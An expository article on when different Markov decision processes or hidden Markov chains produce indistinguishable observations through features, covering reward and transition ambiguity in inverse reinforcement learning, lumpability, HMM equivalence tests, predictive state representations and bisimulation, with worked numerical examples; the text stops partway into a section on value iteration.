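# When different Markov decision processes look the same through a set of features

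## Environments, features and what it means for two environments to look the same

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent acting step by step in an environment that responds partly at random. Engineers and economists use MDPs to work out good decisions and to explain the decisions people make. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from rewards how to act in an unknown MDP. All of these tasks are easier when the correct MDP is known, but often it isn't. An observer may see only a few measurements of each state, or only what an agent does. Several MDPs with different rewards or dynamics can then fit all the observations, and more observations of the same kind will not narrow them down. Whether this matters depends on how the MDP will be used.

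### The Markov decision process

A finite MDP has a set $S$ of states and a set $A$ of actions. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$, and the agent receives a reward $R(s,a,s')$. If the reward is random, $R(s,a,s')$ is its mean. A reward that comes $k$ steps later counts $\gamma^k$ as much, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action but not on anything earlier, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

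Some authors let the reward depend on the state alone, others on the state and action or on the whole transition. In *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, Batra (2026) proves that this choice changes how much an agent's optimal actions reveal about the transition probabilities.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for acting: $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. Following a policy produces a trajectory of states, actions and rewards, and the return is the discounted sum of the rewards along it, $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots$. A reward of 5 at every step, with $\gamma = 0.9$, gives a return of $5/(1-0.9) = 50$. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return for an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

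$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\bigr].$$

The value of a state is the average reward of the next step plus the average discounted value of the next state. This gives one equation per state, and together the equations have exactly one solution. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state. Several policies may be optimal, but they all have the same values.

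We call an MDP an environment when it is the unknown we are trying to identify. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) use "environment" only for an MDP without its reward, but "environment without reward" is less likely to be misread.

### Features

A feature map $\phi$ assigns to each state the part of it that an observer sees or a learner uses. In its simpler form, it is a many-to-one map. For example, a cleaning robot with only a bump sensor gets the same reading in every corner of the house, so $\phi$ maps all the corners to one feature, and the robot has to treat them as one aggregated state. The feature projection of an environment is its description through $\phi$ alone.

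The other form is a vector of numbers, $x(s) = (x_1(s), \ldots, x_d(s))$, from which a learner approximates the value of a state by a weighted sum, $\hat V(s) = w_1 x_1(s) + \cdots + w_d x_d(s)$. Merging is the special case with one component per group, equal to 1 for the group's members and 0 for all other states. A vector can also limit the values a learner can express, even when it distinguishes every state. For example, if three states have the single features 0, 1 and 2, an observer can tell them apart, but their approximate values have to be 0, $w$ and $2w$, whatever the true values are. Environments become hard to tell apart because two states have equal features, not because of this limit.

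The feature projection of an MDP is usually not an MDP, because the next feature can depend on earlier features as well as the current one. For example, if two rooms have the same features but only one adjoins the exit, the robot's route into the room helps predict where it will go next. The projection is still an MDP when grouping states by their features gives a bisimulation, which requires states in the same group to have equal rewards and equal probabilities of moving to each group.

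### Indistinguishable environments

Whether two environments look the same depends on the features, the kind of data and the policies. The data may be sequences of features, actions and rewards; demonstrations, meaning the behaviour of an agent that pursues the reward; or preference comparisons, in which somebody ranks trajectories. Two environments are indistinguishable, relative to a feature map, a data source and a set of policies, if every possible observation has the same probability in both.

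For sequences the condition has a convenient form. Let $h$ be a finite history of features, actions and rewards, and suppose that the policy chooses each action from the visible history alone. The probability of $h$ in environment $M$ is then a product,

$$\Pr\nolimits_M^\pi(h) = \Pi(h)\,L_M(h),$$

where $\Pi(h)$ multiplies together the policy's probabilities for the actions taken, and $L_M(h)$ multiplies together the environment's probabilities for what followed them. The factor $\Pi(h)$ does not depend on the environment. So two environments $M$ and $M'$ look the same under $\pi$ exactly when $L_M(h) = L_{M'}(h)$ for every history that $\pi$ can produce.

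Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, use this definition for environments in which a hidden finite automaton, driven by the visible history, sets the probabilities of the next observation. They compare it with a stricter one, global equivalence, which requires equal likelihoods on all histories, including those the policy never generates. If a Bayesian learner starts with weights $w$ and $w'$ on $M$ and $M'$, its odds after seeing $h$ are $wL_M(h)/w'L_{M'}(h)$. The likelihoods are equal for any history the policy generates, so they cancel and the odds remain $w/w'$ at every sample size.

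The product form fails if whoever chose the actions saw more than the records contain. Suppose a doctor treats only the patients who look gravely ill, and the files don't record how patients looked. If half of the treated patients recover, the treatment may have raised their chances from one in five, or it may have had no effect. Fu, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes*, study MDPs with such unrecorded state variables. In these MDPs, an analyst cannot identify from the records how actions affect rewards and later states, even by using the entire past at every step. In a fully observed MDP, by contrast, under mild conditions the Bellman equation lets an analyst recover the expected return of any policy.

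Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer a reward function from demonstrations of an agent's behaviour. If two rewards lead the agent to the same policy, and hence to the same distribution of trajectories, demonstrations cannot distinguish them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes this ambiguity as a property of the model rather than of a particular estimator, since every estimator receives identically distributed data in both cases. Likewise, preference comparisons cannot distinguish two rewards that rank all trajectories alike, however many comparisons one collects.

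### A worked example

Consider two environments, A and B, each with two hidden states that share one feature, so the observer sees rewards but never the state. At each step the agent can wait, and the environment then picks one of the two states at random, with equal probability and regardless of the current state. In A, the first state gives a reward of 10 and the second gives 0. In B, each state gives a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability.

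An agent that always waits sees the same distribution of data in A and B. In both, each reward is 10 or 0 with equal probability, independently of earlier rewards, so any particular sequence of $n$ rewards has probability $2^{-n}$. This is true even though the agent visits every hidden state, spending half its time in each.

Now the agent also has a second action, a button it has never pressed. Pressing it makes the first state 90% likely on the next draw. In A, the average reward for pressing is $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0 = 9$. In B, the average is 5, because the coin determines the reward in both states. With $\gamma = 0.9$, always waiting gives an expected return of 50 in either environment, while always pressing gives 90 in A and 50 in B.

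Two models can therefore look the same under one policy and different under another. Somewhat surprisingly, this can happen even when the first policy visits every state, as Murjani and Patel prove with a small maze. One model of the maze stores an initial cue, left or right, and shows it again when the agent runs to the far end. The other has no memory and shows left or right there with equal probability. A policy that only waits reaches both of the cue-tracking states, each with probability one half, but cannot separate the models. The history "wait, see left, run, see right" would separate them, because it has probability 0 in the model with memory and 1/4 in the model without. Murjani and Patel also give a more everyday example. Whenever a delivery on a certain shipping route arrives late, a freight planner sends the next period's goods another way, believing that lateness persists from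 one period to the next. The planner's files record both the route and the delays, but the planner can never use them to test this belief. A single shipment sent on the same route right after a late delivery could test it.

### Differences in rewards, in transitions, or in both

Environments A and B have the same transition probabilities and differ only in their rewards. A third environment, C, has the same rewards as A, 10 in the first state and 0 in the second, but its button has no effect, so both states are always equally likely to be drawn.

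| Environment | First state pays | Second state pays | Chance of first state after a press | Mean reward after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 90% | 9 |
| B | 10 or 0, fair coin | 10 or 0, fair coin | 90% | 5 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 50% | 5 |

A and C differ only in their transitions. They look the same to an agent that only waits, but pressing the button distinguishes them. B and C differ in both transitions and rewards, yet no policy can distinguish them, because the rewards are a sequence of fair coin tosses under every policy. The difference in rewards exactly hides the difference in transitions. An observer who assumes one of the two, such as the button's effect, can draw a definite conclusion about the other, but that conclusion depends on the assumption being correct.

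Work on IRL usually takes the transitions as given and tries to infer the reward. Some of the remaining ambiguity in the reward is trivial. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant in every state, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment (a decision process without its reward). An agent with rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) in four states therefore behaves just like one with (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). They call this representational unidentifiability and regard it as a matter of units. They also include the case of a constant reward, which is consistent with any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal. They call the more serious kind experimental unidentifiability, in which rewards that express different incentives make the same observed policy optimal. For example, a mouse that runs down a corridor to a box containing cheese and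 a warm lamp may want the cheese or the lamp.

Batra instead lets only the transitions vary. The optimal actions for every reward of the form $R(s,a)$ do not, in general, determine the transition probabilities, and there is a counterexample with only two states and two actions in each.

Transitions can stay ambiguous for an observer of features too. In *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026) construct two environments without reward. (A POMDP, or partially observable MDP, is an MDP whose agent receives readings in place of the state.) Each environment has three states in a row, and the middle and right-hand states give the same readings under every action. One action moves the state at random. In the first environment, it leads from the left end to the middle with probability 0.5, and from the middle back to the left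 end with probability 0.5. In the second, these probabilities are about 0.526 and 0.475. Their product is 0.25 in both environments, so a two-step trip out and back is equally likely in each, and the remaining probabilities compensate similarly on longer trips. The readings have the same distribution for every sequence of actions, so trying another action cannot tell the two environments apart, as it could for A and B.

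### Too little data, or data of the wrong kind

A finite set of observations can leave two kinds of doubt. The economist Tjalling Koopmans proposed to separate them by imagining that we know the full probability distribution of the observations, "the limit approachable but not attainable by extended observation". *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski, 2024) quotes the passage. Doubt that this knowledge would remove is a problem of statistics, and any that would remain is a problem of identification.

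Both occur in the example. An agent that waits 100 times can estimate the chance of a 10 with a typical error of 0.05, and after 10,000 waits the error is 0.005. But these waits leave the odds between A and B unchanged. If the agent instead presses the button ten times, and nine presses pay 10 and one pays 0, the odds shift towards A by a factor of $1.8^9 \times 0.2$, or about 40.

Within a single run, a learner whose odds never change looks much like one that is learning slowly. Murjani and Patel compared the two in simulated corridors where the only informative action is at the far end. A policy that walks the corridor but never tries that action has an identification problem, because it gathers no evidence at any sample size. An agent that acts at random has a statistical problem, which more data will fix. It gathers evidence slowly because, in a corridor of depth $d$, it finds the right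 sequence with probability near $2^{-d}$. At depth eight, 25 random trajectories produced average evidence of 0.39 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or odds of roughly 2.5 to 1, whereas 25 planned trajectories produced 15.05.

Given two candidate models, one can check which problem it is before collecting any data. Their algorithm runs both models side by side, visits each pair of hidden states that the policy can reach, and tests whether the policy ever takes an action there for which the models predict different observations. If so, the data can separate the models. Otherwise, the models are equivalent under that policy, and repeating the search with the untried actions allowed will find the missing experiment, if one exists. The test assumes exact probabilities. Estimated probabilities almost never match exactly, even when the true ones do, so in practice the comparison needs a tolerance.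 A suitable tolerance exists once the estimation error is below a quarter of the smallest real difference. For A and B, whose chances of a 10 after a press are 0.9 and 0.5, the error must be below 0.1.

Solving an identification problem requires a different kind of data, and the right kind depends on the case. In the example, it comes from pressing the button. For the mouse, it comes from a second maze, with the lamp moved away from the cheese. Amin and Singh show that a learner who can choose the transitions freely can eliminate experimental unidentifiability with a small number of such environments. For the hospital files, Fu and colleagues use an instrumental variable, which is a recorded variable that influences the outcome only through the treatment. They must also assume that the unrecorded variables have no lasting influence of their own, which cannot be established from the records.

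### When non-uniqueness is harmless

Some ambiguities are harmless. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), ambiguity about a reward does no harm if all the rewards compatible with the data lead to the same result in the intended use. For example, someone who wants an optimal policy needs only a reward with the right optimal policies.

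Suppose an agent has only ever waited and could be in A, B or C. If pressing carries no penalty, the agent should press without needing to know which environment it is in, because pressing is better than waiting in A and equally good in B and C. If each press carries a penalty of 1, the best action depends on the environment. Pressing then yields 8 per step in A but only 4 in B and C, while waiting yields 5 in all three. With $\gamma = 0.9$, waiting forever in A loses 30 in expected return compared with pressing, and pressing forever in B loses 10 compared with waiting. The penalty makes the ambiguity harmful even though the data from waiting are unchanged.

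Judging whether the ambiguity is harmless also requires a complete list of candidate environments. An environment with the same rewards as A, but whose button makes the second state 90% likely, also fits the data from waiting. In that environment, pressing the button without a penalty gives an average reward of only 1. Calling the ambiguity harmless after comparing only A, B and C means excluding this environment for reasons other than the data.

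The same ambiguity can be harmless for one purpose and harmful for another. The transition models that Batra studies are interchangeable for choosing actions under any reward on states and actions, but they make different predictions about what will happen next, which matters for forecasting. The environments of Shaw and colleagues work equally well for planning towards a goal defined by the readings. But planning to reach the middle state in particular requires knowing how it differs from its look-alike, which the readings do not determine.

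## Markov chains observed through a function, from 1957

When an agent follows a policy that depends only on the current state, an MDP becomes a Markov chain, which has states and transition probabilities but no choices. An observer who sees only the features then sees a function of the chain's state. Statisticians were studying this situation in the 1950s, and their work contains simpler forms of several ideas later applied to MDPs.

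Suppose a chain cycles through three states in the order a, b, c. The feature map shows a as 0 and both b and c as 1, so the observer sees 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. After a 0, the next symbol is always 1. After a 1, the next symbol depends on the one before it. If that was 0, the chain is in b and the next symbol is 1. If it was 1, the chain is in c and the next symbol is 0. The observed process therefore isn't Markov, even though the hidden chain is. In this example the last two symbols are enough to predict the next one perfectly, but for many chains no fixed number is enough.

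### Groupings that preserve the Markov property

Some groupings do no such damage. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell gave the condition in their textbook *Finite Markov Chains* (1960). A chain is lumpable if, for any two groups $G$ and $H$, all states in $G$ have the same total probability of moving into $H$:

$$\sum_{t \in H} P(t \mid s) = \sum_{t \in H} P(t \mid s') \quad \text{for all } s, s' \in G.$$

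For example, let the rows and columns of this matrix stand for a, b and c, and group b with c as before:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.5 & 0.3 \\ 0.4 & 0.1 & 0.5 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both b and c move to a with probability 0.4 and stay in their group with probability 0.6, so the condition holds. The observer sees a two-state Markov chain that goes from 0 to 0 with probability 0.2 and from 1 to 0 with probability 0.4. The three-state cycle fails the condition because b never moves to a and c always does.

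Only the totals matter, so replacing the last row with (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) would not change what the observer sees. Lumpability therefore makes the observed process simple, but it does not make the hidden chain easier to recover.

This condition, strong lumpability, works for every starting distribution. Weak lumpability requires only that some starting distribution makes the observed process a Markov chain. Consider

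$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.2 & 0.4 & 0.4 \\ 0.6 & 0.2 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here b moves to a with probability 0.2 and c moves to a with probability 0.6, so strong lumpability fails. But every move into the group is equally likely to land on b or c. If the chain starts in a, the two states are equally likely whenever the observer sees a 1, so the chance that a 0 follows a 1 is always 0.4. If the chain starts in b, that chance is 0.2 at the first step and 0.4 after every later 1, so no single transition matrix describes what the observer sees. Bisimulation extends strong lumpability to MDPs by adding actions and rewards.

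### Different chains, same observations

Blackwell and Koopmans (1957), in *On the Identifiability Problem for Functions of Finite Markov Chains*, studied the inverse problem of determining which hidden chains could have produced the observed sequences, given the probability of every such sequence. Koopmans here is the statistician Lambert Koopmans, not the economist Tjalling Koopmans.

There can be more than one. With a shown as 0 and b and c as 1, compare

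$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0.2 & 0.4 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.2 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0.6 & 0.2 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and let both chains start in a. In $M$ the state after a is always c, while in $M'$ it is b or c with equal probability. Yet in both chains the number of 1s between one 0 and the next is one with probability 0.4, two with probability 0.2, three with probability 0.128, and so on identically. Since every 0 puts the chain back in a, the whole observed processes are identical too. The reason is that state c of $M$ behaves exactly like an even mixture of states b and c of $M'$. Its probability of moving to a, for instance, is 0.4, which is the average of 0.2 and 0.6.

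Blackwell and Koopmans studied a chain with four hidden states, two shown as 0 and two as 1. They assumed that the two states in each pair differ in their probability of moving to the first pair, which rules out strong lumpability. They also assumed that knowing one earlier symbol changes the chance of a 0, so that the chance after 00 differs from the chance after 0, and the chance after 01 differs from the chance after 1. Under these assumptions, eight probabilities, each involving at most four symbols, determine the probability of every sequence of any length. The proof uses a recurrence that expresses the probability of a long sequence as a weighted sum of the probabilities of two shorter ones. A four-state transition matrix has twelve free entries, because each row must sum to 1, so even unlimited data supply only eight numbers for twelve unknowns.

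Edgar Gilbert generalised this in 1959. For each symbol $\epsilon$, he took a table with a row for each possible past $s$ and a column for each possible future $t$, where each entry is the probability of observing $s$, then $\epsilon$, then $t$. The rank $n(\epsilon)$ of this table is the number of independent ways in which the past can still affect the future when the current symbol is $\epsilon$. In the three-state cycle, $n(0) = 1$, because the state is known after a 0. But $n(1) = 2$, because the future also depends on whether the symbol before the 1 was a 0 or another 1. Gilbert proved that a hidden chain must have at least as many states as the sum of these ranks, which is 3 in this example.

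When a chain has exactly that many states, $N$, the observations leave $\sum n(\epsilon)^2 - N$ parameters of its transition matrix undetermined and determine at most $N^2 - \sum n(\epsilon)^2$. For two symbols of rank 2, these counts are four and eight, in agreement with Blackwell and Koopmans. For $M$, with ranks 1 and 2, they are two and four. The undetermined parameters describe how to remix the states within a group, as in the change from $M$ to $M'$. But the remixed matrix must have no negative entries, and sometimes this rules out everything except renaming the states. The cycle has the same ranks as $M$, but the only other three-state chain that produces 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 is the one that swaps the names of b and c, because one of the two look-alike states must always lead to the second 1 and the other must always lead to 0.

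### The linear-algebra test

Gilbert's answer was still partial. *Identifiability of hidden Markov information sources and their minimum degrees of freedom* (Ito, Amari and Kobayashi, 1992) gave a test that works for any two chains, and *Local Equivalence Problem in Hidden Markov Model* (Hayashi, 2018) restates it in simpler notation. The test reduces each chain to the part that affects the observations, then checks whether a change of coordinates turns one reduced chain into the other. For $M$ and $M'$, the test goes as follows.

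1. Split each transition matrix by symbol. $W_0$ keeps the entries of $M$ that lead to a state shown as 0 and has zeros elsewhere, and $W_1$ does the same for 1. If the row vector $p$ is the starting distribution and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, the next symbols are $y_1, \ldots, y_n$ with probability $p\,W_{y_1} \cdots W_{y_n} \mathbf{1}$.
2. Treat two distributions over hidden states as the same if they give every future sequence the same probability. In $M$ no two distributions do, because the chance of seeing 0 next and the chance of seeing 1 and then 0 already tell them all apart.
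3. Find the vectors that the past can produce. Starting from a, the chain $M$ has the vector $(1, 0, 0)$. Seeing a 1 turns it into $(0, 0, 1)$, and a second 1 turns that into $(0, 0.2, 0.4)$. The entries are joint probabilities of the symbols and the state, so they need not sum to 1. For $M'$ the corresponding vectors are $(1, 0, 0)$, $(0, 0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Each set spans the whole three-dimensional space.
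4. Look for an invertible matrix $T$ that turns one starting vector into the other, $pT = p'$, and satisfies $W_y T = T W'_y$ for every symbol $y$. The two chains produce the same process exactly when there is one.

The vectors from step 3 leave only one candidate:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying out confirms that $T$ works for both symbols. Its last row is the even mixture described above. With such a $T$, every sequence has the same probability in both chains, because we can move $T$ to the right through the product $pT\,W'_{y_1} \cdots W'_{y_n}\mathbf{1}$ one factor at a time, turning each $W'$ into a $W$, until it reaches the column of ones. It has no effect there because its rows sum to 1.

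$T$ does not have to be a table of probabilities. Its inverse here contains the entries 2 and −1, so state c of $M'$ corresponds to "twice c minus b" in $M$, which is not a state or mixture of states that the chain could be in.

Hayashi adds that comparing observed sequences up to a certain length also answers the question. That length is the number of symbols needed to complete step 2, plus the number needed for step 3, plus 1, taking the larger number where the chains differ. For $M$ and $M'$ it is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5.

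*Equivalence and Reduction of Hidden Markov Models* (Balasubramanian, 1993) reports that the algorithm of Ito and colleagues takes time exponential in the size of the chain. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm that also covers hidden Markov models (HMMs) in general, where each state may emit its symbols at random. To compare two starting distributions, the algorithm keeps a list of vectors, beginning with the difference between the distributions. It multiplies each vector on the list by each symbol's matrix and adds the result if it isn't a linear combination of vectors already there. With $n$ states the list can hold at most $n$ vectors, even though the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. The two distributions are equivalent if no vector on the list affects the next symbol's probability. The same search can compare two chains by treating them as disconnected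 halves of a single chain.

Ito and colleagues describe the identifiability problem as completely solved. *Learning Parametric-Output HMMs with Two Aliased States* (2015) counts their result among the partial solutions, because it covers only chains in which each state emits one particular symbol. This restriction matters little, at least for deciding equivalence. Hayashi points out that random symbols become a function of the state if the hidden state is enlarged to include the symbol. *Equivalence of state representations for hidden Markov models* (Vanluyten, Willems and De Moor, 2008) describes the complete set of models equivalent to a given minimal model.

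### Predictive state representations

With actions, there is one matrix for each pair of action and observation instead of one for each symbol. The algebra is otherwise much the same, and so is the ambiguity. For example, no sequence of actions can tell apart the two environments of Shaw and colleagues. One state of the second environment behaves like a 95-to-5 mixture of the first environment's two look-alike states.

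One way to avoid the ambiguity is to do without hidden states, as Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed in *Predictive Representations of State* (2001). They call a sequence of actions and observations a test. The prediction for a test is the probability of getting its observations if the agent takes the test's actions. A predictive state representation (PSR) consists of the current predictions for a few core tests, which are enough to calculate the prediction for any other test. In a linear PSR, the calculation is a weighted sum.

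Their example has five positions in a row. The action "float" moves the system one position left or right with equal probability, as far as the ends allow, and always gives the observation 0. "Reset" sends the system to the right-hand end and gives 1 if it was already there, and 0 otherwise. Immediately after a reset, a second reset is certain to give 1. After one or two floats the probability is 0.5, after three or four it is 0.375, and it continues to fall towards 0.2. The prediction depends on the number of floats since the last reset, which can be arbitrarily large, so no fixed number of past observations is enough to make it. The predictions for five core tests are enough. Each test is to float a set number of times, from zero to four, then reset and see a 1. After each float, the new prediction for each of the first four tests is the old prediction for the next test, and the new prediction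 for the fifth is a weighted sum of the old predictions.

Littman and colleagues prove that if the smallest POMDP for a system has $n$ states, a linear PSR for that system needs at most $n$ core tests. In *Predictive State Representations*, Singh, James and Rudary (2004) derive PSRs without mentioning hidden states. They put all predictions into an infinite table $D$, with one row for each history and one column for each test, and describe it as "the system itself" rather than a model of it. The rank of $D$ is the number of core tests required.

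$D$ is unique because it contains only the probabilities of observations given actions, so two environments that agree on all of these have the same table. A POMDP splits the table into a product $D = BU$, where $B$ holds the probability of each hidden state after each history and $U$ holds the probability of each test from each hidden state. For any invertible matrix $Q$, $(BQ^{-1})(QU)$ is the same table, and if the new factors correspond to valid probabilities, they give a second POMDP for the same system. The chains $M$ and $M'$ are an example with no actions. After the history 01, both produce 0 next with probability 0.4, and 1 then 0 with probability 0.2. Their predictions agree after every other history too, although their transition matrices differ in every row. There is often more than one choice of core tests, but the choice only changes which columns of $D$ one writes down, and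 two people who choose the same tests will get the same numbers.

The weights in a PSR can be negative, unlike transition probabilities, so PSRs can describe some systems that hidden-state models cannot. Singh and colleagues cite Herbert Jaeger's example of a process whose table has rank 3 but which no finite HMM can generate. Dharmadhikari's *Functions of Finite Markov Chains* (1963) showed, in a related example, that a process can have finite ranks in Gilbert's sense without coming from any hidden chain with that number of states.

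A PSR cannot represent quantities that depend on the hidden state and never appear in the observations. Littman and colleagues studied prediction without rewards. If the agent observes its rewards, the table includes them and a planner can maximise them. But a PSR cannot express a new goal such as "reach the middle state", because it has no middle state to attach the reward to.

Shaw and colleagues tested how much this matters in simulated hallways, where the agent had to reach a middle state with ambiguous readings. In one hallway, when they rewarded the readings typical of the middle, the planner made needless resets, because an agent equally likely to be anywhere in the hallway gets the same mixture of readings as an agent in the middle. When they attached the reward to the middle state of a learned POMDP, the planner behaved correctly, but only after the estimated transition probabilities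 had begun to converge. In a second hallway, where the middle state had more distinctive readings, rewarding the readings was enough, and with little data it worked better than rewarding the state.

### When the hidden model is recoverable

The full POMDP could be recovered in those hallways because no two states had the same distribution of readings under every action. When some states do have the same distributions, the method of Shaw and colleagues recovers only the total probability of each group of such states. The standard fitting method, expectation–maximisation, did worse in their experiments. It repeatedly converged to models that predicted the observations correctly but had the wrong matrices, an error that a researcher who checks only predictions would miss.

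If every state has its own distribution of outputs, much less data can be enough. *The Statistical Geometry of Latent Recovery in Hidden Markov Models* (2026) treats models in which each state emits numbers from a bell curve with its own centre. The joint distribution of two successive observations then determines the centres, the starting probabilities and the transition matrix, up to renaming the states. Recovering them becomes more sensitive to errors as the centres get closer together. Without further assumptions, the error bound for the transition probabilities scales as the separation to the power $-(2K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of states. With three states, halving the separation multiplies the bound by 32.

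Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, prove a comparable result for environments with actions. If a candidate model explains the data almost as well as the true one, then its transition and observation probabilities are close to the true ones, again up to renaming. For models with no more states than observations, they require that no state's distribution of observations is a weighted sum of the others', a condition that two look-alike states violate. They also require an invertible transition matrix for every action, and data from a policy that tries every action after every observation and keeps returning to every state. They extend the result to some models with more states than observations, but the pair of environments built by Shaw and colleagues shows that no extension can cover all such models.

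Many identifiability theorems are generic: they hold for all but a negligible set of parameter values. A feature map puts the model inside that negligible set because it makes every output probability exactly 0 or 1, which would almost never happen in a matrix with randomly chosen entries. Ohta (2020), in *On the Realization of Hidden Markov Models and Tensor Decomposition*, makes this point about tensor decomposition, a method that generically finds the smallest HMM for a process but does not solve the problem when the observation is a function of the state.

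Zubia and Jansen (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification*, prove that an algorithm can decide whether any other model produces the same observations as a given finite HMM, using memory polynomial in the size of the model's description. Comparing two given models takes polynomial time, but deciding whether a model is unique within its family is coNP-hard, even for simply described families and only two symbols. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide uniqueness in every case.

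## Merging states without changing the problem, 1991 to 2006 and after

Bisimulation, or probabilistic bisimulation in full, is the MDP counterpart of lumpability in Markov chains. Robin Milner and David Park introduced bisimulation around 1980 to define when two concurrent programs behave alike, and Kim Larsen and Arne Skou extended it to random behaviour in work published in 1989 and 1991. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, applied it to planning, where the aim is to replace a large MDP with a smaller one that has the same solution. In a fuller account in 2003, Givan, Dean and Matthew Greig compared several kinds of equivalence between states and found bisimulation the most appropriate, according to Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004) in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*.

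### Bisimulation

Let $R(s,a)$ be the mean reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. A grouping of the states is a bisimulation if any two states $s$ and $s'$ in the same group satisfy, for every action $a$ and every group $G$,

$$R(s,a) = R(s',a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{t \in G} P(t \mid s,a) = \sum_{t \in G} P(t \mid s',a).$$

An MDP can have several bisimulations. Putting each state in its own group always produces a bisimulation, which *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) calls "the least interesting one". Every MDP also has a unique coarsest bisimulation, and two states are bisimilar if it puts them in the same group.

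Take an MDP with one action and four states. States 1 and 2 pay 0, and states 3 and 4 pay 1.

| State | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 or 3, with probability 0.5 each |
| 2 | 0 | 2 or 4, with probability 0.5 each |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |

States 1 and 2 are bisimilar, and so are 3 and 4. The merged MDP has a low state, which has reward 0 and moves to the high state with probability 0.5, and a high state, which has reward 1 and always moves to the low state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the low state has value 3.10 and the high state 3.79. Each of the four original states has the same value as the merged state that replaces it.

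The merged MDP does not determine the original. In the original, states 1 and 3 form one loop and states 2 and 4 form another, and the agent never crosses between them. If state 1 led to state 4 instead of state 3, an agent that started in state 1 would soon leave it for good and spend the rest of its time in the loop of 2 and 4. The low group would still move to the high group with probability 0.5, so the merged MDP would be the same, and somebody who saw only the groups and the rewards could not tell the two environments apart. This is harmless if only the rewards matter, but not if a later task requires something in state 3.

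Bisimulation is sufficient but not necessary for two states to look alike to such an observer. Suppose that state $p$ leads to $m$, which then gives a reward of 1 or 2 with equal probability. State $q$ leads to $m_1$ or $m_2$ with equal probability, and $m_1$ always leads to the reward of 1 and $m_2$ to the reward of 2. If all other rewards are zero, the reward sequences from $p$ and $q$ have the same distribution, but $p$ and $q$ are not bisimilar because neither $m_1$ nor $m_2$ is bisimilar to $m$. The difference would matter to an agent that sees the state and can stop at the intermediate state for a reward of 1.5. From $q$, it would stop at $m_1$ and continue at $m_2$, for an undiscounted average of 1.75. From $p$, it would average 1.5 whether it stopped or continued.

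Computer scientists call $p$ and $q$ trace equivalent because every sequence of actions produces the same distribution of observations from both. *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, Panangaden and Precup, 2009) shows that the relationship between trace equivalence and bisimulation depends on how much of the state the agent can observe and what kind of observations it gets.

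### Finding the groups

Dean and Givan find the coarsest bisimulation by starting with groups that are too large and splitting them:

1. Put two states in the same group if they have the same reward for every action.
2. Look for a group $C$, a group $B$ and an action for which the states of $C$ have different probabilities of moving into $B$.
3. Split $C$ so that states stay together only if these probabilities are equal, then go back to step 2. Stop when step 2 finds nothing.

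The algorithm never separates bisimilar states. Suppose each current group is a union of groups in the coarsest bisimulation, as is true after step 1. Two bisimilar states have the same probability of moving into each group in the coarsest bisimulation, and therefore into $B$, which is a union of some of those groups. So step 3 keeps the two states together, and each new group is again a union of groups in the coarsest bisimulation.

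In the four-state example, step 1 produces the low and high groups, and step 2 splits neither. If state 2's chance of leaving rises from 0.5 to 0.6, states 1 and 2 have different probabilities of moving into the high group, so the algorithm separates them. States 3 and 4 then lead to different groups, so it separates them too, and no states remain merged. A change from 0.5 to 0.501 would have the same result.

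When the MDP is given as a table, Givan, Dean and Greig's version of the algorithm takes on the order of $|A||S|^3$ operations. Large planning problems are usually written more compactly, with each state described by a list of true-or-false variables. For these, Dean and Givan prove that finding the coarsest grouping is NP-hard if the algorithm has to describe each group by a logical formula in its simplest form. They also show that several planning algorithms of the 1990s amount to minimising the MDP and then solving the smaller one, sometimes with more splitting than necessary. Extra splitting only wastes effort, provided the final grouping is still a bisimulation.

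An optimal policy for the merged MDP is also optimal in the original. One way to see this is through value iteration, a standard method for computing optimal values. It starts with $V_0(s) = 0$ in every state and repeats

$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a \Bigl[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_n(s') \Bigr].$$

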